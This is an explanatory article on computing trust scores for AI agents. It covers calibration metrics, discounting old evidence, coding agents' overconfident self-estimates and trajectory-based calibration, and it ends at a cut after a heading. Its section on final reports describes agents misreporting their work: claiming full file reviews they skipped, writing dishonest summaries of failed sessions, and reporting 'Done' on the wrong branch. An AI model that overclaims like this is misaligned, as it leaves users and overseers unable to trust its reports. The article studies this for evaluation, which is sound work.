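# Trust scores for AI agents: accounting for overconfidence and for the passage of time

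## What a trust score measures and why stated confidence matters

A trust score for an AI agent is a number or level used to decide how much the agent may do without anyone checking it. An agent here is an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks, such as editing files, running programs or sending mail, whereas a plain chatbot only answers questions. The agent's operator computes the score from evidence. The best evidence is a checked outcome, which is a task result that someone has checked for correctness independently of the agent. Much of the thinking behind these scores is older than AI agents. Psychologists and engineers have long studied how pilots and plant operators come to rely on automation, and meteorologists worked out how to grade probabilistic forecasts.

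Two problems in particular make these scores unreliable. Agents present uncertain reasoning as settled, so users cannot tell which results need checking, and operators keep giving old results as much weight as recent ones.

### The decision the score serves

The purpose of a trust score is to let people spend less on monitoring and verifying agents they trust more. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes "graduated authority", in which agents with little trust work under caps on transaction value and mandatory oversight, while agents with a strong reputation work with minimal intervention. The score therefore governs actions as well as answers. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students who used a general-purpose agent, notes that when an agent sends an email or modifies a file, its user has to judge both whether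 the output is correct and whether the agent should have acted at all.

A little arithmetic shows how the score enters the decision. Suppose that checking a result takes 10 minutes, and that an error which slips through costs 100 minutes to repair. Skipping the check pays only if the chance of an error is below 10/100, or 10%. In general, with $p$ for the chance that the result is right, $c$ for the cost of a check and $L$ for the cost of a missed error, it pays to accept the work unchecked when

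$$1 - p < c/L.$$

The score is an estimate of $p$. $L$ represents the stakes, which vary with the task. If the agent is about to delete a database and the loss would be 10,000 minutes, the same 10-minute check is worth doing unless the chance of an error is under 0.1%. So it can be right to let an agent draft an email but not send one, even if its score is the same for both tasks.

Pranav V, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents*, illustrate this with a patch that fixes a failing test. If a developer reviews the patch before accepting it, correctness and fit with the surrounding code matter most, because the developer will catch any problems. If the agent commits the same patch without review, nobody will notice a subtle mistake until it causes a failure in production, so the severity of failure matters most. They conclude that trust is not a single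 measurable property of an AI system, and they decline to offer a numerical metric. This is a serious objection to giving a whole agent a single score. The objection is weaker against a score for one kind of task under one review arrangement, provided the operator accounts for the severity of failure in the threshold rather than in the score.

### Trust, trustworthiness and the domain

A trust score has to distinguish trust, which belongs to the person relying on the system, from trustworthiness, which belongs to the system itself. Everyday talk conflates the two. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (2025) defines trustworthiness in relation to a target task. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) also distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, the behaviour that may or may not follow from it. They use the term overtrust for trust that exceeds what the system can do.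 One of their examples is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

A trust score should estimate how trustworthy an agent is, so that people can base their trust and reliance on it. It should therefore not be based on how often users accept the agent's work or how highly they rate it in surveys, because these measure the users' behavior and opinions. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which people report trusting a system but do not use it, and other research in which they call AI untrustworthy but follow its advice. The paper also separates trust in a system's performance from trust in its morality, since a system can be both highly capable and deceptive. A success rate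 on checked tasks is evidence only of performance.

The score also has to belong to a domain, a class of tasks for which the operator keeps a separate record. Everett and colleagues put the question as "Trust which AI to do what?" If an agent gets 95% of 900 routine bug fixes right and 40% of 100 database migrations, its overall success rate is 89.5%. That figure describes neither kind of work and would be badly misleading for the next migration. Tomašev and colleagues note that an agent can also inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. One remedy they discuss is a portfolio of credentials, each for a specific skill or domain. Lee and See had earlier used the term "functional specificity" for a similar distinction in human trust, which is high when a person's trust tracks the separate functions of a machine rather than the machine as a whole.

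### Confidence and how to grade it

Even within one domain, a success rate is an average, so the user can't tell from it whether the result on the screen is right. The obvious place to look for that information is the agent's expressed confidence, which is the level of certainty its output conveys, either as a number ("80%") or through its wording ("this is definitely the cause").

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes three signals of a language model's confidence: the probabilities it assigns to the words of its answer, the confidence it states when asked, and behaviour such as hedging or refusing. These can differ, so a model may do well on one and badly on another. Users and downstream software usually see only the text, so stated confidence and hedging matter most in practice.

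**Calibration** is agreement between expressed confidence and success rate. When a calibrated agent makes claims with 80% confidence, 80% of them are true. The **confidence gap** is a cruder measure, equal to average expressed confidence minus success rate. An agent that averages 95% confidence and succeeds on 80% of tasks has a gap of 15 percentage points, which means it is overconfident. An agent with a gap of zero can still be poorly calibrated, because overconfidence on some tasks can cancel out underconfidence on others. For example, an agent might express 95% confidence on half its tasks and get 75% of them right, then express 65% confidence on the other half and get 85% right. Its average confidence and success rate are both 80%, but its confidence is off by 20 points in each half. Researchers therefore often report the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups claims by confidence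 and averages the absolute gaps, weighting each group by its number of claims. This agent's ECE is 0.20.

**Discrimination** is how well confidence separates successes from failures, regardless of its average level. The usual measure is AUROC. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with 0.5 for a random ranking. An AUROC of 0.78 means that the correct answer has higher confidence in 78% of such pairs, counting ties as half.

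The **Brier score** responds to calibration and discrimination together. For $N$ tasks, with $p_i$ for the stated probability of success on task $i$ and $y_i$ equal to 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, it is

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

Lower scores are better. An answer given with 95% confidence scores 0.0025 if it is right and 0.9025 if it is wrong. The score is named after Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. His own version, in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), adds the error on "rain" to the error on "no rain", so its values are twice as large and range from 0 to 2.

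Brier wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to write down something other than what they thought. Such a score is now called a **proper scoring rule**, a formula under which stating one's true probability gives the best expected score. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls the rule strictly proper if no other statement does as well. The Brier score is strictly proper. If the true chance of success is 80%, the average penalty is 0.16 for stating 80%, 0.1825 for stating 95% and 0.20 for stating 100%. If the penalty were the absolute difference between probability and outcome instead of the squared difference, it would average 0.32 for stating 80% and only 0.20 for stating 100%, so the formula would reward false certainty. A proper rule changes an agent's behaviour only if somebody trains or selects agents by it.

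### Two agents with the same success rate

Consider Agent A and Agent B, each right on 80 of 100 tasks. Agent A attaches 95% to every answer. Agent B attaches 95% to 60 answers, of which 57 are right, and 57.5% to the other 40, of which 23 are right. (The fussy 57.5% is there to make Agent B exactly calibrated.) For Agent A the Brier score is

$$0.80 \times 0.0025 + 0.20 \times 0.9025 = 0.1825.$$

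For Agent B the 57 confident successes, 3 confident failures, 23 hesitant successes and 17 hesitant failures give

$$\frac{57(0.05)^2 + 3(0.95)^2 + 23(0.425)^2 + 17(0.575)^2}{100} \approx 0.126.$$

Nobody could tell Agent A from Agent B using a log that only marks outputs right or wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out more generally that two models with equal accuracy are "not interchangeable" if only one of them flags its errors. With the earlier figures, a check takes 10 minutes and each missed error wastes 100. Assume also that a check always finds an error. A user who believes Agent A's stated 95% confidence accepts everything, misses 20 errors and loses 2,000 minutes. A user who knows that the real rate is 80% has to check all 100 tasks, which takes 1,000 minutes, because nothing in Agent A's output shows which answers are wrong. With Agent B, the user checks only the 40 hesitant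 answers, which takes 400 minutes and catches 17 of the 20 errors. The 3 missed errors add 300 minutes, for a total of 700.

Two more agents show why calibration and discrimination need separate names. Agent C states 80% confidence on every task. Agent D sorts its tasks into the same two groups as Agent B but inflates its confidence to 99% for one and 92% for the other.

| Agent | Confidence | Right answers | Confidence gap | AUROC | Brier score |
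|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% on all 100 | 80 | +15 points | 0.50 | 0.183 |
| B | 95% on 60, 57.5% on 40 | 57 and 23 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.126 |
| C | 80% on all 100 | 80 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.160 |
| D | 99% on 60, 92% on 40 | 57 and 23 | +16.2 points | 0.78 | 0.175 |

Agent C is perfectly calibrated and no help in choosing what to check. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) warns of exactly this case: constant confidence equal to overall accuracy yields an ECE of zero while right and wrong answers get identical scores. Something milder turns up in real measurements. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a model's verbal confidence, a signal from its internals and the consensus in its behaviour. The three ECEs lay between 0.036 and 0.043, too close to rank. Yet behavioural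 consensus had more than double the resolution of verbal confidence, resolution being the part of the Brier score that rewards different confidence levels for having different success rates. (The ECEs come from somewhat different sets of questions for each signal, so the near-tie is rougher than the decimals suggest.)

Researchers disagree about which property to put first. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* prefers AUROC because self-reported confidence is often on the wrong scale, which doesn't affect the ranking that AUROC measures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense find AUROC less useful for deployment because an agent can inflate all its confidence numbers without changing its AUROC. The example of Agent D suggests that each view is right for a different kind of user. An operator who takes Agent D's 92% at face value accepts everything and loses 2,000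 minutes, but one who has logged its stated confidence next to checked outcomes knows that "92%" has meant 57.5%, and does as well as with Agent B. Such a log can't fix Agent A or Agent C, because their output contains no ranking to rescale. For a trust score, discrimination is therefore harder to obtain than a correct scale, and the operator has to log the stated confidence to get any use out of it.

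Published model evaluations are of little help here. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the technical reports and model cards of nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, though they offer this as an illustration, not a complete survey. Anyone who wants calibration results for an agent will probably have to collect them. There is some reason to do so, since Tomašev and colleagues describe current models as prone to overconfidence even when they are wrong.

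### How outputs mislead

The simplest failure is a wrong answer that nobody checks. Its harm goes unnoticed, as with the unreviewed patch, and it also makes the score less reliable. If the operator counts every result without a complaint as a success, the wrong answer raises the score. Otherwise, it leaves no checked outcome to score.

A right answer that rests on weak evidence is harder to deal with, because it is correctly logged as a success. An agent might guess the cause of a bug and happen to be right, but guessing will not keep working. Pranav V and colleagues describe how such weakness spreads when several agents work in a chain. An assumption in a design document is harmless while the design is still under discussion, but once another agent writes code based on it, later agents treat it as settled. Finding such weakness requires examining how the agent worked, which Tomašev and colleagues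 call process-level monitoring and which takes more resources than checking results.

People can also mistake fluent wording for evidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite studies in which people tend to act on a wrong answer if it sounds confident and to double-check a correct one if it sounds hesitant. Their legal example is language models that fabricate court decisions and cite them with complete assurance. The harm to a trust score is partly statistical, because wording affects which outputs people check. If a reviewer checks only Agent B's 40 hesitant answers, the logged success rate is 57.5%, even though the agent is right 80% of the time. An agent that sounded most confident when it was wrong would get too high a score, because its failures would escape review.

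### Two questions about time

Agent B's record from March may no longer be a good guide in October, for two reasons. First, the agent may have changed. A language model does not wear out while it sits idle, but its provider may replace it, and its operator may alter its instructions or tools. Any of these changes could make the agent better or worse. Second, the evidence may be out of date even if the agent hasn't changed, because the codebase has grown or users have begun to send it different work. Lee and See use the term temporal specificity for how closely trust follows changes in what a machine can do, including those caused by the situation around it.

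If checked outcomes show that an agent has got worse, its estimated success rate should fall. If there are no recent checked outcomes, the estimate should stay the same but become less certain. For example, 80 successes in 100 fresh tasks support a 95% interval of roughly 71% to 87% for the true success rate. If age has left those 100 results worth only about 10 fresh ones, the best guess is still 80%, but the interval widens to roughly 49% to 94%. A cautious operator may well demand more checking in that case. Formulas for discounting old evidence differ in whether they lower the estimate or only widen the interval. An operator who lowers the estimate only because months have passed is claiming that the agent got worse, and needs a reason to think so.

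## Coding agents asked to predict their own success

An operator who wants to know whether an agent's work is right could ask the agent. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested how well that works for programming. They drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which agents fix or extend existing code repositories and success is measured by automated tests. The tasks are fairly large, with changes averaging 107 lines across about four files. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35 of the 100 tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 27 and Gemini 3 Pro solved 22.

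A second agent, running on the same model as the one that did the work, made the estimates. Before the work began, this estimator saw the task description and could read the repository. During the work, it looked at the run so far after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. After the work, it reviewed the finished patch (the proposed changes to the code). Kaddour and colleagues also repeated this last review with an instruction to look for bugs before giving a number. Because both agents used the same model, the estimates could differ only because of what the estimator saw and how it was asked. The estimator judged whether an agent like itself would succeed, or had succeeded, and the working agent was never asked about itself.

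### Estimates before and after the work

After the work, the agents' estimates of their success averaged 73% for GPT-5.2-Codex (true success rate 35%), 77% for Gemini 3 Pro (22%) and 61% for Claude Opus 4.5 (27%). All three models were also heavily overconfident before the work.

| Model | Estimate | Confidence gap | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | before the work | +35 points | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
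| GPT-5.2-Codex | after the work | +39 points | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | after, looking for bugs | +26 points | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | before the work | +77 points | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | after the work | +55 points | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | after, looking for bugs | +40 points | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | before the work | +37 points | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
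| Claude Opus 4.5 | after the work | +34 points | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | after, looking for bugs | +20 points | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

All nine sets of estimates in the table have worse Brier scores than a forecast that always gives the agent's average success rate. GPT-5.2-Codex solves 35% of such tasks, so predicting 35% every time would score 0.35 × 0.65, or about 0.23. The same method gives 0.17 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.20 for Claude Opus 4.5. An operator with a log of checked outcomes would have made less accurate predictions by using the agent's own estimates instead of the logged success rate.

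The agents mostly erred by overestimating their chances. Across all models and methods, 62% of the predictions on failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the predictions on solved tasks were below 30%. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates before starting work averaged 99%. Using the earlier figures of 10 minutes for a check and 100 for a missed error, a user who believed those estimates and skipped every check would lose 7,800 minutes to 78 failures, while checking all 100 tasks would have taken 1,000. The experiment did not reward high estimates, so the agents were overconfident even without the incentive that an operator creates by tying autonomy to stated confidence.

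The estimates ranked the tasks almost at random, so subtracting a constant excess of confidence would not fix them. Estimates made after the work had an AUROC of 0.58 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.55 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.51 for Gemini 3 Pro. Estimates made before the work ranked the tasks slightly better for all three models, even though the estimator had less information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a finished patch draws attention to how plausible the code looks and away from how hard the task is. They may be right, but the evidence is thin. The 95% interval for GPT-5.2-Codex runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it, so the difference could easily be noise.

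Taking the higher of the two estimates for each task gave the best ranking for GPT-5.2-Codex (0.68) and Claude Opus 4.5 (0.65), but also the largest confidence gaps for both models. Taking the lower estimate reduced overconfidence but ranked the tasks worse, so someone who can correct the scale afterwards might still prefer the higher one.

Asking several models doesn't correct the overconfidence either. Before the work, all three models predicted the same outcome on 87% of the tasks (counting an estimate above 50% as a prediction of success), and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. When the reviewers looked for bugs, agreement fell to 44% of tasks, and 38% of the shared predictions were correct. A trust score that treats agreement between models as independent confirmation would therefore count the same mistake several times. Favouritism towards a model's own patches doesn't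 fully explain the overconfidence. In a smaller test on 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro's, but Gemini 3 Pro rated GPT-5.2-Codex's patches 19 points higher than its own. Both models were overconfident in every pairing.

### Doubt that carries no information

If confidence fell when a run was going wrong, an operator could stop the run early or call in a person. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three quarters. GPT-5.2-Codex's fell from 67% to 63% to 47%. Kaddour and colleagues call this drop "cold feet", and it affected 97% of Claude Opus 4.5's tasks and 71% of GPT-5.2-Codex's.

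But confidence fell by similar amounts on solved and failed tasks. The average estimates for the two groups stayed within 5 points of each other throughout. For Claude Opus 4.5, the drop was larger on solved tasks (46 points) than on failed ones (38 points). A rule that stopped any run whose estimate fell below 30% would have stopped successful and failing runs alike. Gemini 3 Pro is a partial exception. Its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 during the work, though its estimates were still 45 points too high on average at the last checkpoint.

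Claude Opus 4.5's halfway estimates have an ECE of 0.19, better than any of its ECE figures in the table, but their AUROC is only 0.52. The average estimate fell from 58% to 17% and happened to pass the true success rate of 27% near the halfway checkpoint. An operator who looked only at calibration would choose this checkpoint and get almost no help in deciding which runs to stop.

The same model's estimated chance of success averaged 17% when three quarters of the work was done and 61% when it judged the finished patches. Because Claude has no single level of confidence on these tasks, a log of its estimates has to include when each question was asked and how it was worded, or the numbers will not be comparable.

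### Bug-hunting review and Platt scaling

Estimates made after the work were best calibrated when the reviewer was told to find problems. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. Across the models, the share of failed tasks given a 70% or higher chance of success fell from 72% to 45%.

One of the patches shows what the instruction can do. The task concerned OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue, whose search results were supposed to include a certain identifier. The agent added the identifier to the list of fields that the search fetches by default. An ordinary reviewer saw that the line matched the way the code handled other identifiers and gave the patch an 85% chance. The bug-hunting reviewer followed the data further and found that a later function, which assembles the response, would leave the field out even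 if the search returned it. It gave 25%, and the patch failed. (In another of the paper's examples the bug-hunting reviewer still gave 85% to a patch that failed, so the instruction is no guarantee.)

The review lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates almost uniformly, by 11 points on solved tasks and 12 points on failed ones. A uniform drop improves calibration when the agent is overconfident, but it doesn't help distinguish good patches from bad ones. To do that, the review would have to lower the estimates for bad patches more than those for good ones.

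**Platt scaling** provides a useful comparison. It is a statistical correction that takes past estimates and outcomes and fits a curve from one to the other. If $s$ is the stated confidence, a simple version of the corrected probability is

$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(as+b)}},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are two numbers chosen to fit the checked outcomes. Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling to GPT-5.2-Codex's ordinary reviews and got an ECE of 0.01, far below the 0.30 that the bug-hunting instruction achieved. No additional review was needed, whereas bug-hunting cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23.

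The correction did not change discrimination. With a positive $a$, it rescales the estimates without changing their order, so the AUROC stays at 0.58. With the illustrative values $a = 0.69$ and $b = -1.145$, a stated 95% becomes 38% and a stated 50% becomes 31%. These estimates are calibrated but close together. If a check takes 10 minutes and a bad patch loses 100, the user should accept a patch unchecked only when its estimate is above 90%, and every corrected estimate is far below that. The user therefore checks every patch, as they would if they knew only the 35% success rate. After correction, GPT-5.2-Codex is close to Agent C in the earlier table, which stated 80% on every task.

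The error of 0.01 is also specific to these 100 tasks. In a new sample of 100, the success rate would typically differ by about 5 points by chance alone, so an operator who reused the correction should expect a larger error.

The review may have added information for the other two models. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates fell by 18 points on failed tasks and 5 on solved ones, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell by 16 and 8. The gap between failed and solved tasks is not statistically significant for either model (p = 0.18 and p = 0.09), so I would not rely much on these results. For a trust score, a more sceptical reviewer is worth paying for only if it picks out failures better than a recalibrated version of the cheap one, not merely because its estimates are lower. If neither can pick out failures, the ranking has to come from another source, such as the record of the run.

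### Other models, other tasks

The experiment covers only programming, where tests show whether a prediction was right, and its 100 tasks leave wide margins of error. The estimators could read the code but not run it, so a reviewer with a working test environment might do better. All three developers have since released newer models. Later evidence, from different tasks and questions, supports the finding of overconfidence better than the finding that agents can't rank their own work.

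Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chances of success on 1,140 short Python tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. Barkan and colleagues then offered the models a series of nine contracts, each paying $1 for a correct program and costing $1 for a wrong one. They chose tasks so that the model could solve half of them, which meant that accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts throughout the series and made roughly no profit. After failing some tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut its acceptances to about half and made money, although it had become no better at telling which tasks it could do. The models' choices were approximately rational given the probabilities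 they stated, so their bad decisions came from errors in those probabilities. An overconfident agent that decides for itself when to call for help will therefore call too rarely.

In a third experiment, Barkan and colleagues asked for an estimate after every tool call on 499 larger repository tasks. The Claude Sonnet models became more confident as they worked, the opposite of the result in the cold-feet experiment. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they later solved and slowly on tasks they later failed, so their ranking improved at first and then fell below its starting point. The two results are hard to compare because Barkan and colleagues questioned the working model itself, whereas the cold-feet experiment used an observer told to look for signs of confusion, and the models and tasks also differed. A change in confidence during a run is poor evidence of success or failure until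 someone has tested it on that agent with that question.

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) collected 2026 models' predictions of their own success on command-line tasks before they started work. GLM-5.2, a strong open-weight model, was overconfident by 13 points on one benchmark and 15 on a harder one. Two small models were more overconfident, with gaps of 22 and 24 points for Tmax-9B and 38 and 41 for Qwen3.5-9B. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. These predictions seem to have depended on how the task looked and very little on which model would attempt it.

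A confidence gap also depends on how hard the tasks are. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports preliminary studies in which agents rebuilt programs from scratch and then scored their own work from 0 to 100. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by 20 points on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol also scored itself too high. Claude Opus 5 mostly scored itself too low, typically by more than 10 points. This is weak evidence against overconfidence, because Opus 5's accuracy was 96.8%, and an agent at that level can't overrate itself by more than 3.2 points on average. On one program where both did badly, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol guessed around 70%, when their true scores were 7% and 14.5%.

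A new model needs a new correction to its stated confidence, as well as new evidence of its success rate. Subtracting 20 points would have been about right for Opus 4.8, but Opus 5's estimates were already about 10 points too low, so the same correction would have left them about 30 points too low. The model may not account for the whole change, because Opus 4.8 was asked during the task and Opus 5 was asked in a follow-up message. Operators also can't assume that a newer model needs less correcting. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that newer ones were not always better calibrated.

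*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) provides the best evidence that agents can partly rank their own work. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday jobs in simulated apps, the confidence agents stated after a run had an average AUROC of 0.72 across four models. That is useful, and well above the near-chance figures for SWE-bench Pro. But a method that drew on experience from earlier tasks ranked the work better, with an AUROC of 0.86.

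### Claims of success in the final report

Most users never ask an agent for a percentage. They read its closing message, where "done" implies near-total confidence. Developers have begun to measure how often such messages are false and to publish the results in system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests at release. Digital Applied (2026) describes one such test from Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Each model had to summarise a coding session in which tests failed and features were missing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Opus 4.8.

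Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, checked agents' reports against the record of what they did and found that overclaiming is still common, whereas those figures suggest that the problem is nearly solved. They had twelve models review sets of files in 1,140 runs, and counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. In 67.9% of runs the agent skipped at least one file. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews the agent explicitly claimed full coverage, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Fable 5 left 53 of its 100 reviews incomplete and falsely claimed full coverage in 39 of those 53.

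The two tests probably measure different behaviours. In Anthropic's test, the failures appear in the session that the model has to summarise, whereas in a file review nothing goes visibly wrong and the agent has to notice and report something it did not do. A low rate of false claims about failed tests is therefore weak evidence that the agent will report skipped work. Smyth and colleagues quote a related weakness from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which says that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". They also note that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours seen in coding work.

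Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 76.8%. A trust score based only on defects found would rank these honest agents last, even though their users knew that more checking was needed. The operator therefore has to record what the agent claimed as well as what it achieved.

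Smyth and colleagues developed the five demanding scenarios behind these rates mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, and they warn against applying the rates to agent work in general. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), reporting an action that never took place was among the rarest failures on general tasks, at 2.5%. An agent can also mislead without inventing anything. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) catalogues misleading claims, of which 235 (69.3%) overstate the success of the task. In one case, the agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed its branch and reported "Done". It had taken each of these steps, but the pull request that the user wanted updated was tracking a different branch.

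The tests don't cover what the user asked for in a case like that, so passing them can't serve as the checked outcome. The grader has to compare the agent's report with the request. *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark of senior engineering work, fails an attempt that misses a single critical point, and caution helped there. On one task, Claude Opus repaired more than Claude Sonnet, but it opened its report with "I've fixed the fraud labeling" while known problems remained, and it failed. Sonnet described the one bug it had fixed and said what it could not fix without the actual data.

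## Estimating confidence from the whole run instead of the final answer

Suppose a coding agent has to find out why a web service keeps crashing. It reads the error log, then guesses, without checking, that a timeout setting is to blame. It edits the setting, restarts the service, sees no crash for a minute and reports the bug fixed. The agent may have good reason to be confident in its last step, because the edit went through and the service started. The guess is the doubtful step, but the agent's final report gives the timeout as the cause.

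A language model chooses each action by reading the record of the run so far. An ordinary agent's record contains what it did and saw, but not how unsure it was, so a guess from step two looks like an established fact at step three. Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, call this a "spiral of hallucination". Mao (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, points out that a confidently wrong action also produces a misleading tool result, which can make the agent appear more certain at the next step. For instance, a search for the wrong person returns plenty of pages about that person.

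Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, give a short proof that the last step can be too optimistic. Suppose a task succeeds only if all $T$ of its subgoals do, that subgoal $t$ has a chance $p_t$ of being right, and that these chances are independent given the run. Then

$$P(\text{success}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t \;\le\; \min_t p_t \;\le\; p_T.$$

The last step's confidence $p_T$ is therefore never too low and usually too high. But the proof doesn't cover agents that go back and repair a bad step, and how often agents do this matters a lot.

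### Holistic Trajectory Calibration

Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), a method by Zhang, Xiong and Wu at Salesforce, estimates an agent's chance of success from the full record of its run, called the trajectory, without asking the agent anything. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each one. If several tool names were about equally likely, the one it picked will have a fairly low probability. HTC collects these probabilities for every step.

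Runs differ in length, so HTC reduces each one to 48 features. It summarises each step by figures such as its average token probability and its volatility (the standard deviation divided by the mean), then combines these figures across the whole run.

| Family | Number of features | What they describe | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | 19 | how confidence changes during the run | last step's confidence minus the first step's |
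| Position | 14 | the first and last steps | average confidence in the last step |
| Stability | 10 | how steady confidence is | average volatility of the tokens |
| Structure | 5 | the number and length of steps | average tokens per step |

A logistic regression turns the features $x_1, \dots, x_{48}$ into a probability of success:

$$C = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_{48}x_{48} + b)}}.$$

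HTC uses the same curve as Platt scaling, but with 48 inputs instead of one. Unlike Platt scaling, it can rank runs differently from their original confidence scores, because two runs with equally confident endings may differ elsewhere. HTC learns its weights from runs with known outcomes. HTC-Full keeps every feature, while HTC-Reduced uses a penalty that sets many weights to zero. Zhang, Xiong and Wu chose a simple model because labelled runs are expensive. With 100 to 400 runs to learn from, HTC had lower and steadier errors than neural networks.

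The tests of HTC covered eight benchmarks, with agents that could write Python code and search the web. Three benchmarks ask factual questions (SimpleQA, HotpotQA and StrategyQA) and four require harder reasoning (MATH500, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE). Only GAIA, with 165 tasks that involve planning and several tools, comes close to the work people give agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers and agreed with human experts 90–95% of the time on a subset, so some of the grades that HTC learned from are probably wrong.

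The table compares HTC-Reduced with the average token probability of the last step. "Rescaled" means after temperature scaling, a correction that has one adjustable number.

| Benchmark | Method | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | last step | 0.101 | 0.699 | 0.186 |
| SimpleQA | last step, rescaled | 0.071 | 0.698 | 0.178 |
| SimpleQA | HTC-Reduced | 0.068 | 0.752 | 0.140 |
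| GPQA | last step | 0.424 | 0.614 | 0.413 |
| GPQA | last step, rescaled | 0.139 | 0.610 | 0.258 |
| GPQA | HTC-Reduced | 0.102 | 0.706 | 0.213 |
| HLE | last step | 0.686 | 0.604 | 0.561 |
| HLE | last step, rescaled | 0.436 | 0.628 | 0.278 |
| HLE | HTC-Reduced | 0.031 | 0.644 | 0.090 |

The fairer comparison is with the rescaled rows, since anyone with labelled runs can rescale. On SimpleQA, rescaling achieves nearly all of the improvement in calibration, and HTC adds a better ranking. The same is true of GPQA, where the AUROC rises from 0.610 to 0.706, the most useful result in the table.

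The large improvement on HLE is less impressive than it looks. Temperature scaling in its usual form can pull an estimate towards 50% but never past it, so it can't turn high confidence into the low estimates that suit an agent that nearly always fails. If 10% of runs succeeded, giving every run a 10% chance would produce a Brier score of 0.09, the same as HTC's. In one of the paper's examples, the agent miscalculated the frequency of the last note of a German folk song. The last step's confidence was 0.973 and HTC's was 0.052, but a calibrator based only on the agent's low pass rate on this exam would also have given a low number.

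Run length accounts for much of the calibrator's performance. On runs pooled from seven benchmarks, the five structure features alone had an AUROC of 0.783, against 0.843 for all 48 features. Length also affects features in other families. The feature labelled "attention entropy", for example, measures how evenly confidence is spread over the tokens of a step, and it tends to rise with the number of tokens. The pooled figures overstate performance within a benchmark, since HTC-Reduced did not exceed 0.816 on any single one. A calibrator can do well on a mixture just by telling hard benchmarks from easy ones. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) warns that pooled scores reflect the depth of the run and the difficulty of the task as well as foresight. An operator should therefore measure AUROC separately in each domain.

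### How far the calibrator transfers

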